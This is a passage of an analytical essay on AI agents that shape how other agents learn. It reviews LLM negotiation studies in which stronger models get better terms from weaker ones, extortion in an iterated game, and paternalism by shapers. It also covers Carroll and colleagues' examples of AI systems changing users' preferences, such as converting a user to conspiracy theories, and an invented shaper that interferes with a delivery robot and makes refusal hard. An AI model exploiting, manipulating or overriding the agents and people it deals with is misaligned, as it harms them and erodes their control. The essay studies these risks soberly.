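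People represented by the weaker model, Haiku, mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. After seeing the results of all four runs, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction, though the fairness ratings were almost identical. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices, so a user could not easily make up for having the weaker model.

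In a larger simulation, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models negotiate over 50 products, including cars, electronics and houses. Every model played buyer and seller against every other. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's budget ranged from 20% below that cost to 20% above the retail price. Stronger models got better prices in both roles, and within one family of models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger ones did better. The seller's ability mattered more than the buyer's. When GPT-3.5, the weakest model, was the buyer, the average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points between sellers, but when it was the seller, the discount varied by only 2.6 points between buyers. These models are now old, and GPT-4o estimated the wholesale costs, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

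Liang and Xu measured shares of the surplus directly. In their game, a buyer who privately knows whether demand is high or low negotiates a quantity and a payment with a seller. The table shows the buyer's share when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini play each role.

| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's share | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 35.2% | 64.8% |
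| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 58.1% |

In both roles, GPT-5-mini got a smaller share against GPT-5.2 than against itself. When selling to the other model, GPT-5.2 earned $931 and GPT-5-mini earned $680. GPT-5.2 got more partly by holding out longer. Every mixed pair reached a deal, and ignoring delay, these deals captured 96.8% of the available value, about the same as when a model bargained with itself. The unequal split would therefore not show up in the agreement rate or the total value.

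General ability did not determine how models from different companies divided the surplus. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max reached highly efficient agreements with itself, but as a seller it kept only 33.6% of the surplus against GPT-5.2 and 21.0% against Google's Gemini-3-Pro. The patience levels set in the prompt affected the division more than the choice of model did. When theory predicted very unequal divisions, the agents agreed on more even ones. With an impatient buyer and a patient seller, for example, the buyer's equilibrium share is about 13%, but the buyers in these negotiations got 40.2%. No one had given these agents a prosocial term, and the cause of their tendency toward even divisions is unknown.

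The weakest models in the study sometimes accepted contracts that lost them money, although they were instructed not to. This happened in 19.2% of negotiations with the lowest tier of models, compared with 0.6% in the middle tier and none in the top tier. Two models that did not reason before answering accounted for nearly all of these contracts. A designer therefore can't treat the weaker side's agreement as proof that the deal leaves it above its baseline.

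Other experiments suggest that current models leave much of their potential advantage unused. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side valued. The agents' reasoning reflected this information early on, but they did not reliably get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the final terms. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied each side's alternatives to a deal and its time pressure. Models mostly did not adjust to their bargaining position and even tended to concede more when it was strong. Final prices clustered at the edges of the feasible range, so one side often got nearly all of the surplus without having bargained well.

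Together, these experiments give good evidence that stronger models often get better terms from weaker ones, but less evidence that they do so by understanding and exploiting the other side. A shaper can also learn which treatment makes a particular learner concede. ShapeLLM is so far the main evidence of what that ability can achieve between language models.

### When a smaller share is still the best on offer

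Someone could defend an unequal division by arguing that the learner's goal is a higher payoff, not a larger share. A learner facing extortion with a factor of 3 gets 1.8 instead of 1. If a shaper raised the surplus from 4 to 20 and left the learner 10%, the learner would gain 2 points, as much as it gains from an equal division of the smaller surplus. People may also be willing to build and run a shaper only if it keeps a large part of the gains. A rule requiring equal shares could then leave the learner with no shaper and only its baseline payoff.

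This reply is strong when the larger total depends on the shaper's larger share. In the running game, however, the extortionate shaper reduces the total from 6 to 5.2. It could raise the learner's payoff from 1.8 to 3 by giving up 0.4 points of its own. Comparing the learner's payoff only with mutual defection leaves out this better alternative.

A smaller share may also be acceptable if the learner can switch to a more generous shaper. Competition would then limit how much any one shaper could keep, even without a prosocial term. But the learner has to notice that it is getting a poor deal before it can look for a better one. In *Project Deal*, the people whom Haiku represented rated their deals as fair as the other participants rated theirs.

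## Whether weighing the learner's payoff leads to paternalism

A shaper can also harm the learner while trying to help it. A prosocial term needs some measure of what is good for the learner, and the shaper tries to increase that measure by influencing what the learner learns. When people treat others this way, critics usually call it paternalism.

### What counts as paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* proposes that an agent acts paternalistically towards another if it interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy, without the other's consent, and only because it believes this will make the other better off or promote the other's interests or values. Acting without consent is not the same as acting against someone's wishes. A person who doesn't know what is happening can neither agree nor object, and a naive learner is always in this position.

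The words "only because" are hard to apply to a shaper that maximizes $u_s + w\,u_l$, because its motives are usually mixed. One workable test, which is not in the encyclopedia, is whether the shaper would have acted the same way at $w=0$. A selfish LOLA agent that moves towards tit-for-tat also benefits the learner, but not for the learner's sake. Under this test, an action can be paternalistic only if the shaper takes it because of the prosocial term.

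Philosophers also distinguish kinds of paternalism by how far they defer to the person. Weak paternalists interfere only when people choose means that would defeat their own ends. They would make someone who prefers safety to convenience wear a seatbelt. Strong paternalists also override ends that they consider mistaken, and would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if the motorcyclist cares more about the wind in their hair than about safety. Soft paternalists allow interference only to find out whether someone is acting voluntarily and knowingly. In John Stuart Mill's example, they may stop a man from stepping onto a damaged bridge if nobody can warn him, but must let him cross once he understands the danger. Hard paternalists may sometimes stop him even if he understands the danger.

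Three questions remain for a shaper: whose standard defines the learner's good, whether the shaper's methods bypass the learner's judgement, and whether shaping changes the learner's aims. The answers differ between artificial and human learners because the artificial learners in the shaping experiments have only a reward that someone else wrote, while a person can dispute the standard, notice the influence, or come to want something else.

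### Overriding the learner for its own good

The shaper can only weigh its own estimate of the learner's payoff. If the learner's choices look mistaken by that estimate, a larger weight gives the shaper a stronger incentive to correct them. The correction works through the learner's updates, so it doesn't require the learner's agreement.

An invented example with an artificial learner shows how this can go wrong. A delivery robot can take a short route or a long one. It makes more deliveries on the short route, but on the long one it also collects street data that its owner values. The robot's reward includes the data, while the shaper's estimate of that reward includes only the deliveries. The shaper can get in the way on the long route, which lowers the robot's payoff there by 2 points and the shaper's own payoff by 1 point a round.

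| Route | Deliveries | Street data | Robot's payoff | Payoff the shaper counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Long, with the shaper in the way | −1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Short | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Left alone, the robot takes the long route and gets 4. If the shaper interferes, the robot's own updates lead it to the short route, where it gets 3. The shaper counts this switch as a gain of 2 points for the robot, so after the switch its objective is $2w-1$ higher per round than if it had left the robot alone. The shaper therefore interferes if its weight is above one half but not if it is below, and when it interferes, the robot loses a point. At $w=3$, the shaper would give up as much as 6 points of its own payoff per round for a change that makes the robot worse off. It does so because it believes the robot benefits, unlike a shaper that inflates its estimates to keep more of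 the gains.

The robot's behaviour is evidence that something is missing from the estimate. A robot that keeps taking the long route either hasn't learned better or earns something there that the shaper doesn't count. Suppose the shaper thinks the choice is a plain mistake with probability $m$. Switching then gains the robot 2 points with probability $m$ and otherwise costs it 1, so the expected gain is $3m-1$. The shaper interferes if

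$$w\,(3m-1) > 1.$$

At $w=1$, the shaper interferes only if $m$, its probability that the robot is mistaken, is more than two thirds. At $w=5$, $m$ only has to be above 40%. If $m$ is below one third, the shaper doesn't interfere at any weight. Allowing for doubt about the estimate therefore limits paternalism without weakening the term's protection against exploitation, as lowering the weight would.

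The learner's own updates protect it in some cases. In the running game, suppose the learner loses $c$ more points by cooperating than the shaper thinks. Against tit-for-tat, the learner moves towards cooperation only if $3 > 1+c$. It then ends up with $3-c$, more than the 1 point from mutual defection. A shaper that sticks to tit-for-tat therefore can't teach this learner to cooperate if that leaves it worse off than mutual defection would, however large $c$ is. The robot has no such protection because the shaper made its preferred route worse, and its best remaining choice gave it a lower payoff than it started with.

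With people, an estimate may also leave out the value of deciding for oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if a person's good includes this, facts about health or income alone can't settle whether interference makes that person better off. If someone in the robot's position lost $z$ points of well-being from the interference itself, and the shaper counted them, the threshold weight for interfering would rise from one half to $1/(2-z)$. At $z=2$ or more, no weight would be enough. Followers of Kant would often reject the calculation, since in their view respect for a person's rational agency can't be traded for welfare.

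### Caring about welfare or about particular goods

Economists draw a related distinction between non-paternalistic altruists, who care about another person's utility as that person sees it, and paternalistic altruists, who care about particular things the other person consumes, such as medicine or healthy food. The term in a shaper's objective has the same formula in both cases, but it is non-paternalistic if $u_l$ is the learner's own reward and paternalistic if $u_l$ is a count of deliveries. When the learners are people, the designer has no reward function to copy and has to choose a substitute, such as the game earnings that the mechanism of Balaguer and colleagues maximized.

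Many people prefer to give particular goods rather than money. In *Is Altruism Paternalistic?*, Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist (2007) let subjects donate either money or nicotine patches to a diabetes patient who smoked. The patient was willing to pay something for patches, but less than the market price. Suppose a patch costs 10 and the patient would pay 6. By the patient's own standard, 10 in cash is better than a patch, so a non-paternalistic donor should give cash. Yet average donations were 40% higher in the group that could give patches than in the group that could give money. When subjects could give both, more than 90% of donations were in patches. The results held when Jacobsson and colleagues replaced money with food stamps, or patches with exercise. Donors may have thought that addiction lowers what a smoker will pay for patches, but they would still have been putting their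 own judgement above the patient's.

*What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020) studied how people decide what is good for others. In a laboratory in Cologne, 303 subjects acted as "Choice Architects", who decided which of three options would be available to another person, the Chooser. Each option combined a payment that day with a payment six months later, and taking more money early reduced the total. One menu offered €15 later, €2 now plus €12 later, or €4 now plus €2 later. The architects had to leave at least one option available.

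Ambuehl and colleagues ruled out several other motives. The architects' own pay didn't depend on these decisions, and they could advise against an option without removing it. Removing an option also couldn't spare the Chooser temptation, because the Chooser ranked all three options without knowing which were available. The architects still removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the middle option and 5.1% for the most patient one. They generally believed their restrictions helped. About 45% of the architects imposed some minimum of patience, while 38% never removed anything.

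The architects' own preferences help explain this. Those who were patient in their own choices imposed more patience on others. Worry about the pull of immediate money doesn't explain it, since the architects imposed slightly more patience when all the payments were delayed. They also wrongly assumed that other people's choices would resemble their own, so patient and impatient architects expected their restrictions to affect the outcome about equally often. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that the interventions were misguided even by the architects' own aims. The architects did take some account of what Choosers thought, and restricted those who called themselves impatient and unhappy much more than those who were content with being impatient.

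These subjects made decisions for other people involving small sums, so we can't use the results to predict how a trained shaper would treat an artificial learner. The results are more relevant to the designers who decide what $u_l$ contains. A designer who sincerely wants to benefit users could write their own ideals into the objective without noticing, and a large $w$ would then make the shaper pursue those ideals more strongly.

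### Making the learner easier to satisfy

Even a perfect measure of satisfaction is a problem if the shaper can change what satisfies the learner. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this case for people in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's reward function depends on a "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and an AI system's actions can alter that state.

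In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first exposure scores −100, but it also turns him into a believer who rates every later exposure at +100. A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment gains from converting him if it expects to interact with him for more than two steps. The system measures his satisfaction correctly, since he really is satisfied after he converts.

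The running game can illustrate the same incentive for a shaper with a prosocial term. (The calculation is not from the paper.) Suppose the shaper can raise the value that the learner places on being exploited from 0 to $x$. Exploiting a cooperating learner then scores $4+wx$ and cooperating with it scores $3+3w$, so the shaper prefers exploitation once

$$x > 3 - \frac{1}{w}.$$

At $w=1$, the shaper prefers exploitation to mutual cooperation only if the learner values being exploited at more than 2. At $w=2$, the threshold is 2.5. If the learner comes to value being exploited as highly as mutual cooperation, no weight on its payoff will stop the shaper from exploiting it. A selfish shaper would exploit the learner even at $x=0$, but it would have no reason to make the learner content unless contentment kept the learner cooperating. The prosocial term gives the shaper a reason to make the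 learner content even when this doesn't affect cooperation.

Planning further ahead can make the problem worse. Carroll and colleagues consider cases in which a person has two possible reward functions and the change between them is permanent. They prove that if the change allows a higher average reward than the system could ever get without it, every optimal policy brings the change about when the horizon is long enough. Adding up the learner's payoff over a long run is otherwise the best way to stop a shaper from luring the learner and then exploiting it, but when the learner is a person whose aims can change, it can also give the shaper an incentive to change them. Shortening the horizon doesn't reliably fix this. A recommender system that looks only one step ahead recommends clickbait, whereas one that looks further ahead avoids it because clickbait eventually makes users lose trust in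 the recommendations.

These are small theoretical examples with known reward functions, and they don't show how often real systems influence people in this way. Such influence isn't always bad, since teachers and therapists also change what people want. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical structure can describe welcome or unwelcome influence, depending on the situation it is taken to represent. A shaper therefore can't determine from the objective alone which changes to a learner's aims are legitimate.

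### When there is nothing to override

Much of this doesn't apply to the artificial learners in the shaping experiments. When a language model learns from a payoff table, the table defines everything it is trying to achieve in the experiment, so it has no further view of its own good that the shaper could override. A shaper that knows the table can't misjudge what is good for the learner. It also can't make the learner easier to satisfy, because the updates change the learner's policy but not its reward.

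This reply works well for matrix games but is weaker when a reward represents what a person wants. The delivery robot may have no view about its routes, but its owner has one about the street data, and the shaper interferes with the owner's plans without asking. If this is paternalism, it is towards the owner. Even a shaper that copies the learner's reward exactly could go wrong if the owner's reward function was incomplete.

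Someone could also reply that selfish shaping bypasses the learner's judgement just as much. The learner had no say when the selfish ShapeLLM shaper exploited it. If shaping a learner without its agreement is wrong, removing the prosocial term doesn't make it right. But this doesn't address the worry about the standard. A selfish shaper would have left the delivery robot alone, because it would have lost a point by interfering. The prosocial term gives the shaper a reason to act where it otherwise had none, and those are the cases where a wrong estimate of the learner's good does new damage.

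### Keeping the learner's options open

A shaper can avoid judging what is good for the learner if it is rewarded for keeping the learner's options open. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained a helper to maximize the "choice" of another agent, the leader, without knowing the leader's goal. Their simplest measure of choice counts the states the leader can reach within a given number of steps. Others measure how varied the leader's next actions or later states are likely to be. The idea draws on theoretical work showing that, for most possible goals, the best policy tends to keep more options open.

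The method worked in several simulations. In a small grid, the helper learned to stand on a switch that held a door open so the leader could reach an apple. In a game where two agents must approach an apple together, a helper trained on choice did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, helpers trained on choice protected the leader better than helpers trained on its reward, perhaps because choice gave them feedback at every step rather than only when an adversary caught the leader.

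In another grid, however, the apple lay in a dead-end corridor. When the helper had a short lookahead and put a high weight on future rewards, it stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because a dead end offers few options. This is paternalism again, because the helper applied a standard, "more options", that the leader never accepted. A longer lookahead fixed the problem in this case. Franzmeyer and colleagues froze the leader's policy while they trained the helper, so the experiments don't test what happens when a shaper uses the same objective on a learner.

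Counting the learner's options is also a poor way to protect it in the running game. In a single round, the learner can reach two outcomes whether the shaper always cooperates or always defects, but the best outcome is worth 4 points to the learner if the shaper cooperates and 1 if it defects. Over two rounds, tit-for-tat gives the learner more options than either strategy, because the learner's first move determines the shaper's second and the learner can reach all four outcomes. But the learner can also reach all four if the shaper extorts it by answering cooperation with cooperation only 42% of the time, which leaves the learner with 1.26 points.

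An assistant that keeps one agent's options open can reduce another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed an assistant, a simulated user and a simulated bystander in small grids with walls and movable boxes. They measured empowerment, or how much information an agent's actions carry about the state of the world a few steps later. An agent has zero empowerment if the same thing happens whatever it does. One kind of assistant learned to maximize the user's empowerment, and another learned to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often, out of 100 layouts per row, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than it had alongside an assistant that acted at random.

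| What the assistant can do | Assistant maximizes user's empowerment | Assistant infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

A more capable assistant did not always do more harm. The goal-inferring assistant did the most damage once it could freeze the bystander, and Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment-maximizing assistant already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to stop it. Some of the harm came from inaction, as when the assistant left a bystander trapped in the corner where it started because freeing it would not have helped the user.

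Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment-maximizing assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. It also significantly lowered the user's reward. They weighted the two equally but note that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize, so a designer who replaces payoffs with empowerment still has to choose a weight. The users and bystanders were simulated and followed fixed rules, so it is unclear how people or learners that adapt to the assistant would fare.

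### Deferring to stated preferences

A shaper could instead accept what the learner says it wants. For an artificial learner, this means using the reward its owner supplies, and the main difficulty is that the owner may exaggerate. For people, the difficulty is deciding which statement to accept. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to forget that and order some. The assistant must either override her current request or ignore a precaution she took for exactly this situation.

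Holding a system to a person's initial preferences can also lock those preferences in. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns what he wants, it will keep feeding him more, and if he ever changes his mind, the system will try to change it back. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because he will ask for the same thing as long as he still believes them.

Deference can even change the person's aims. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a poet's life, which he then dislikes. Judged by his initial preferences, the assistant should keep him there.

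Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for people with changing preferences and find that each can lead to unwanted influence or excessive caution. Their most protective proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the allowed policies, it picks one that no other can beat under one reward function without doing worse under another. But in Bob's case the only allowed policy is to do nothing, and this will happen whenever a person's possible selves disagree enough. A shaper that followed this rule would seldom be paternalistic, but it would often be unable to teach people anything that some version of them would object to.

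### Disclosure and the right to refuse

Most objections to bypassing someone's judgement are weaker if the person knows about the influence and can reject it. The closest well-studied case is the nudge, a way of presenting choices that steers people without forbidding anything or changing their incentives much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes levels of transparency in nudges. People may know only how the choices are arranged, as when students see which food is at eye level in a cafeteria. They may also know that someone arranged the choices deliberately and why, or even how the arrangement is meant to influence them.

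Telling people about an influence doesn't necessarily weaken it. The encyclopedia reports a 2014 study by Lowenstein and colleagues on end-of-life care, in which a default option worked just as well when people learned that someone had chosen it because defaults are usually effective. Designers can therefore be open and lose little influence. But disclosure alone may not protect people much, just as knowing that an extortionate partner was a computer program didn't help people.

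Disclosure is still useful as a test. The encyclopedia describes one limited view that an influence restricts people's autonomy if they would reject it on learning about it and it would then stop working. A designer could check this by shaping one group openly and another without disclosure. If the effect disappeared in the open group, the shaper had been relying on people not knowing about it.

A naive artificial learner can't use such information, so disclosure would have to go to the owner, who can change how the learner trains or withdraw it from the interaction.

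The value of a right to refuse depends on what the learner gets if it refuses. If the delivery robot's owner could tell the shaper to stay off the long route, the robot would go back to earning 4 and the harm would disappear. Refusal works well here because the learner was better off before the shaper intervened. It helps much less against extortion in the running game, where the learner gets 1 point if it refuses and the extortionate shaper offers 1.26.

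The prosocial term itself works against this right. By the shaper's calculation, a refusal lowers the robot's payoff by 2 points and the shaper's objective by $2w-1$, so a larger $w$ gives the shaper more reason to make refusing difficult. A designer who wants the learner or its owner to be able to refuse must therefore protect that ability with a fixed limit on what the shaper may do, rather than with another penalty in its objective.

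For people, it also matters when the designer asks. Once Bob has become a believer, he doesn't want to leave, so the designer would have to ask him before the first exposure what kinds of change he would accept. The designer would also have to give him a chance to reconsider at a time when the system isn't influencing him.
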